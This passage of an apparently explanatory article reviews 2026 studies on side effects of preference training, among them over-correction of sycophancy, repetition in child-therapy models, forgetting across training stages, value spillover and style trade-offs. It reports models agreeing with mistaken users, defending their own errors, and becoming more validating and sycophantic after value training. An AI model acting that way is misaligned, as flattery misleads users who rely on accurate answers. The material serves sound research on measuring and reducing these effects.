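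A likely reason for over-correction is that the user is wrong in both kinds of sycophancy the paper defines for training, so disagreeing is always right. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded correct final answers, could learn the same shortcut. SMART, the paper's own method, also rewards each reasoning step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer. It did best on all four measures for these two models. A third model, Llama 2, accepted 72.1% of valid corrections after SMART training, slightly fewer than the 75.2% it accepted with the step-by-step prompt. One-sided training cases therefore don't make over-correction inevitable.

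The comparison doesn't include DPO, but sycophancy pairs can create the same shortcut. If every rejected reply gives in to a mistaken user, the chosen reply holds firm in every pair. A developer could add pairs in which the user is right and the rejected reply refuses the correction. Changing an answer would then be about as common in chosen replies as in rejected ones, and the two would differ mainly in whether changing the answer was justified.

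### When correcting a child leads to repetition

Training can also damage basic abilities, such as ending a reply. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the therapist in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children. The therapy, applied behaviour analysis, relies on clear instructions and on praise for correct responses. If a child says that apples are blue, the therapist should not praise the answer, and if the child replies "I want candy", the therapist should return to the question. The researchers count a model as sycophantic if it affirms the mistake or follows the change of subject.

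The training set had 912 pairs. When a therapy model's own reply was sycophantic, it became the rejected reply, and GPT-4.1 changed as little of it as possible to produce the chosen one. When the reply was good, GPT-4.1 edited it into a bad one to serve as the rejected reply. Ordinary DPO on these pairs raised the share of non-sycophantic replies from 58% to 87% on Qwen2.5-7B, but it also made the model repeat itself. In one test case, a child says that excavators have wings. The model agrees before DPO, but after DPO it corrects the child and then repeatedly asks what type of machine it is.

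Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in two ways. They first gave each model a complete reference reply and measured the probability it assigned to the end-of-reply token. This probability was much lower for the DPO model than for the SFT model. They then compared how much training had changed the probabilities of different words in the reference reply. DPO had changed the probabilities of words shared by the chosen and rejected replies more than their own method did, although those words did not make the rejected replies worse.

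Their method, TD-DPO, reduces the influence of shared words. It replaces the log-probability of the rejected reply with a weighted sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi_{\text{weighted}}(y_l\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The weight w_t is 2 for a token in the rejected reply that differs from the chosen reply and 0.5 for a token that both replies share. The chosen reply keeps its ordinary log-probability. They compared this with weighting only the chosen reply, weighting both replies, and ignoring shared tokens. Repetition in the table is the rate at which four-token sequences recur.

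| Training | Non-sycophantic (%) | Tokens per reply | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.2 | 9.5 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 86.8 | 17.8 | 4.13 |
| Weights on rejected only (TD-DPO) | 92.3 | 7.8 | 0.33 |
| Shared tokens ignored on both sides | 87.9 | 9.3 | 0.45 |
| Weights on both | 90.1 | 11.0 | 1.41 |
| Weights on chosen only | 80.8 | 17.2 | 5.28 |

Lai and colleagues attribute the poor result for weighting the chosen side to stronger updates to shared text, but that version halves the weight of shared tokens in the chosen reply. A simpler explanation is the balance between the two sides. Training makes a shared token more likely in the chosen reply and less likely in the rejected one. In TD-DPO the upward push has a weight of 1 and the downward push 0.5, so shared text, probably including the end-of-reply token, tends to become more likely. Weighting only the chosen side reverses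 this balance, so shared text tends to become less likely. When the weights are equal, the pushes don't fully cancel, because the shared tokens follow different words in the two replies, and the remainder grows with the weight. This explanation predicts how all five preference-trained versions rank by repetition.

DPO produced slightly more repetition (4.57%) when GPT-4.1 wrote replies without having to keep the edits small, so the near-identical pairs were not the main cause of the repetition. DPO also damaged replies in ordinary therapy dialogues without the planted mistakes, lengthening them from 10.3 to 19.3 tokens and raising repetition from 0.58% to 4.34%. TD-DPO left the length of these replies unchanged and raised repetition only to 0.94%.

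All 182 test contexts in the sycophancy benchmark end with a wrong or evasive answer from the child, so a model that never praised anyone would do well. Withholding praise for a correct answer is also a failure in this therapy. Three clinicians rated 20-turn conversations in which GPT-4o played the child, and TD-DPO scored highest of the models, but those ratings don't measure missed praise separately.

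The closest evaluation to an over-correction test uses a different dataset, in which models must accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. TD-DPO scored 73.5% and DPO 70.8%. The published percentages all fit a test of 260 questions, which would make the difference seven answers. The score combines both kinds of question, so it might not reveal a model that rejects nearly every suggestion.

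### When a second preference undoes the first

Developers often train a model on one kind of preference and later add another. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested how the later training affects the first preference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two sets of preference pairs in succession, drawing on four public datasets and trying both orders.

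Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model favours the chosen reply more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means no overall change. Every figure in the table is accuracy on the first preference. The last column gives the result after the first stage of the run in the opposite order, so it shows how training on the second preference alone affects the first.

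| Dataset | Order of training | After first stage (%) | After both stages (%) | Second preference alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 41.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 38.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 86.1 | 80.1 | 45.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 66.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 73.5 |
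| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 51.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 84.3 |

The second stage weakened the first preference in five of the eight runs, left it about the same in one and improved it in two. As the last column shows, the first preference held steady or improved in every run where training on the second alone had raised accuracy on the first to 73% or more. Where training on the second alone had left that accuracy near or below 50%, the second stage lowered it by 6 to 11 points. Eight runs are too few to establish a rule, but with little extra work, a developer can train on a new dataset separately before adding it and test the preference they want to keep.

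A preference's name is a poor guide to how training on it will affect other behaviours, since training for helpfulness lowered harmlessness in HH-RLHF but raised it in PKU-SafeRLHF. The reverse did not hold in PKU-SafeRLHF, where training for harmlessness barely improved helpfulness and later reduced it.

An average can hide this erosion. In the run that trained helpfulness and then harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin on helpful pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23 while accuracy fell by 10 points. A minority of pairs with large margins can raise the average while the model's preference reverses on others. In the corresponding HH-RLHF run, the losses were largest on the pairs where the model had most strongly preferred the helpful reply.

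Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether second-stage updates directly opposed the first preference. The gradients of the two losses were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, so the researchers suggest indirect causes such as drift. As they partly acknowledge, these cosines are weak evidence against direct conflict, because gradients with 84 million entries are usually close to perpendicular and a slight opposition can add up over nearly 300 updates.

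All these figures come from probabilities the models assigned to fixed replies, and the models wrote no new ones. In Chen and colleagues' pilot, a model learned to rank pairs correctly without writing better replies, so users could see smaller or different changes.

### Training one value at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to map side effects more widely in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They chose 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. For 49 of them, they found 4,000 preference pairs in which one reply clearly reflected the value better. They ran DPO separately on each set, starting from four base models that had already undergone SFT on neutral data, and tested every trained model on all 66 values.

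The test uses 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model acts on a value in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training and a′ after, the effect is

$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 45% gives −0.25.

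They then asked whether these effects could be predicted before training. Similarity between the values' descriptions was a poor predictor, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects across DPO and a parallel set of SFT runs. The model's activations were a better one. For each value, they subtracted the average activations for replies that oppose it from those for replies that support it. Comparing the resulting directions gave a correlation of 0.45.

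A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects, which is useful for deciding what to test first but can't replace the tests. Even a perfect similarity measure could reach a correlation of only 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty can affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty.

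In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 15 values, using pairs in which only the chosen reply expressed the value. Training on one value also changed how often the models expressed related values and sometimes opposing ones. Positive values made the models safer, but all 15 values, including deception and violence, made the models more validating and sycophantic and their language more human-like.

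For 13 of the values, Arora and colleagues had to swap the original labels in about half of the pairs. General quality should therefore roughly balance out between the chosen and rejected responses, so it is an unlikely cause. An effect that appears with all 15 values may instead come from something they share, such as the source datasets or the training procedure. One test would be to run DPO on randomly labelled pairs from the same datasets and see whether sycophancy still rises.

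### Repairing one style at the expense of another

Side effects can occur even without training. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, asked eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly, professional or curious, and had a judge model compare the replies with neutral ones of similar length. Asking for one style often changed others. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to be friendly in everyday conversation, the judge rated its reply more professional than the neutral one in 37.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

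They then tried to repair such losses with DPO. To make a friendly model more professional, they asked it to be both friendly and professional and used its reply as the chosen response. The rejected response came from the same model when asked only to be friendly. After training, they again asked only for friendliness and measured both styles. When the original request had made an unrequested style too strong, they trained against that style instead.

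Averaged over 12 combinations of model and setting, DPO moved the unrequested style 29.8 points in the intended direction but lowered the requested style by 26.9 points. In seven of the 12, the requested style ended up on the wrong side of 50%, so the instruction had effectively stopped working. SFT on the same chosen replies improved the unrequested style by 26.6 points and lowered the requested style by 22.1, and the requested style crossed 50% in only two cases. Adding the second style to the prompt improved the unrequested style nearly as much as DPO did (28.5 points) and lowered the requested style half as much (13.5 points), although that average also includes two models that couldn't be trained.

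The rejected replies may explain why DPO has larger side effects. Every rejected reply is strong in the requested style, while the chosen reply has to balance two requirements and often shows less of that style. The contrast therefore favours weakening the style the developer wants to keep. Rejecting confrontational counselling replies, which are highly persistent, may have lowered persistence for the same reason.

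The size of the loss varied widely. Training Llama-3.1-8B to be more informative when asked to be curious cut its curiosity score from 87% to 47%. Training Gemma4-E4B to be more efficient when asked to be an expert raised its expertise score from 60% to 71%. Cho and colleagues noticed that friendly replies lost professionalism partly because of the same things that made them friendly, such as words like "wonderful" and offers of further help. An efficient expert can leave out side issues without seeming less knowledgeable. Cho and colleagues picked the pairs of styles for their surprising side effects, so the average loss may be larger than a developer would usually see.

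### Designing a side-effect test

The studies suggest that training on one behaviour is most likely to shift a second when the difference between chosen and rejected replies favours something the second also depends on. The shift can be helpful, as when training for honesty also improved instruction-following. It is harmful when the rejected replies are good at something the model should keep. Neither the names of the behaviours nor their correlation in ordinary replies predicts these shifts well, so developers have to test for them.

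Suppose a developer has trained a counselling assistant to lecture less. Besides counting lectures, the test should include at least these cases.

| What to test | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite failure | A client argues that nothing needs to change | The model now drops the goal |
| Valid corrections | The model says she drinks daily, and she replies that it's twice a week | The model defends its mistake |
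| Unrelated abilities | A question with a word limit, on another subject | Repetition, excessive length or ignored instructions |
| Later turns | The client is still resisting after five replies | The model gives way or starts lecturing |

The developer should run the same cases before and after training and report each result separately. In a combined score, a drop in lecturing can cancel out a rise in capitulation. The developer should also count refusals and missing answers separately, because they produced the false zeros in ELEPHANT.

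To test whether the model accepts valid corrections, the developer should mix cases where the user is right with cases where the user is wrong, and word them alike so that the model can't tell them apart by tone. The developer can then compare how often the model changes its answer in each kind of case. A model that changes its answer for 70% of correct users and 20% of mistaken ones is responding to the facts. One that does so for 30% of both is less sycophantic than a model that always gives in, but no better at telling who is right.

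Testing later turns requires either a simulated user who keeps pressing or a history in which the model has already gone wrong. Liu and colleagues used the second method. They inserted a reply that violated the model's trained values, added a neutral user message, and checked whether the model returned to those values. They trained 64 models on different sets of six values. Models whose six values had similar activation directions recovered more reliably (rank correlation 0.43), so the choice of training targets can affect behaviour that isn't visible in a first reply.

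A developer needs about 350 test cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted corrections from 72% to 62%, if the two sets of results are independent. A test with 50 cases would usually miss a fall of that size.
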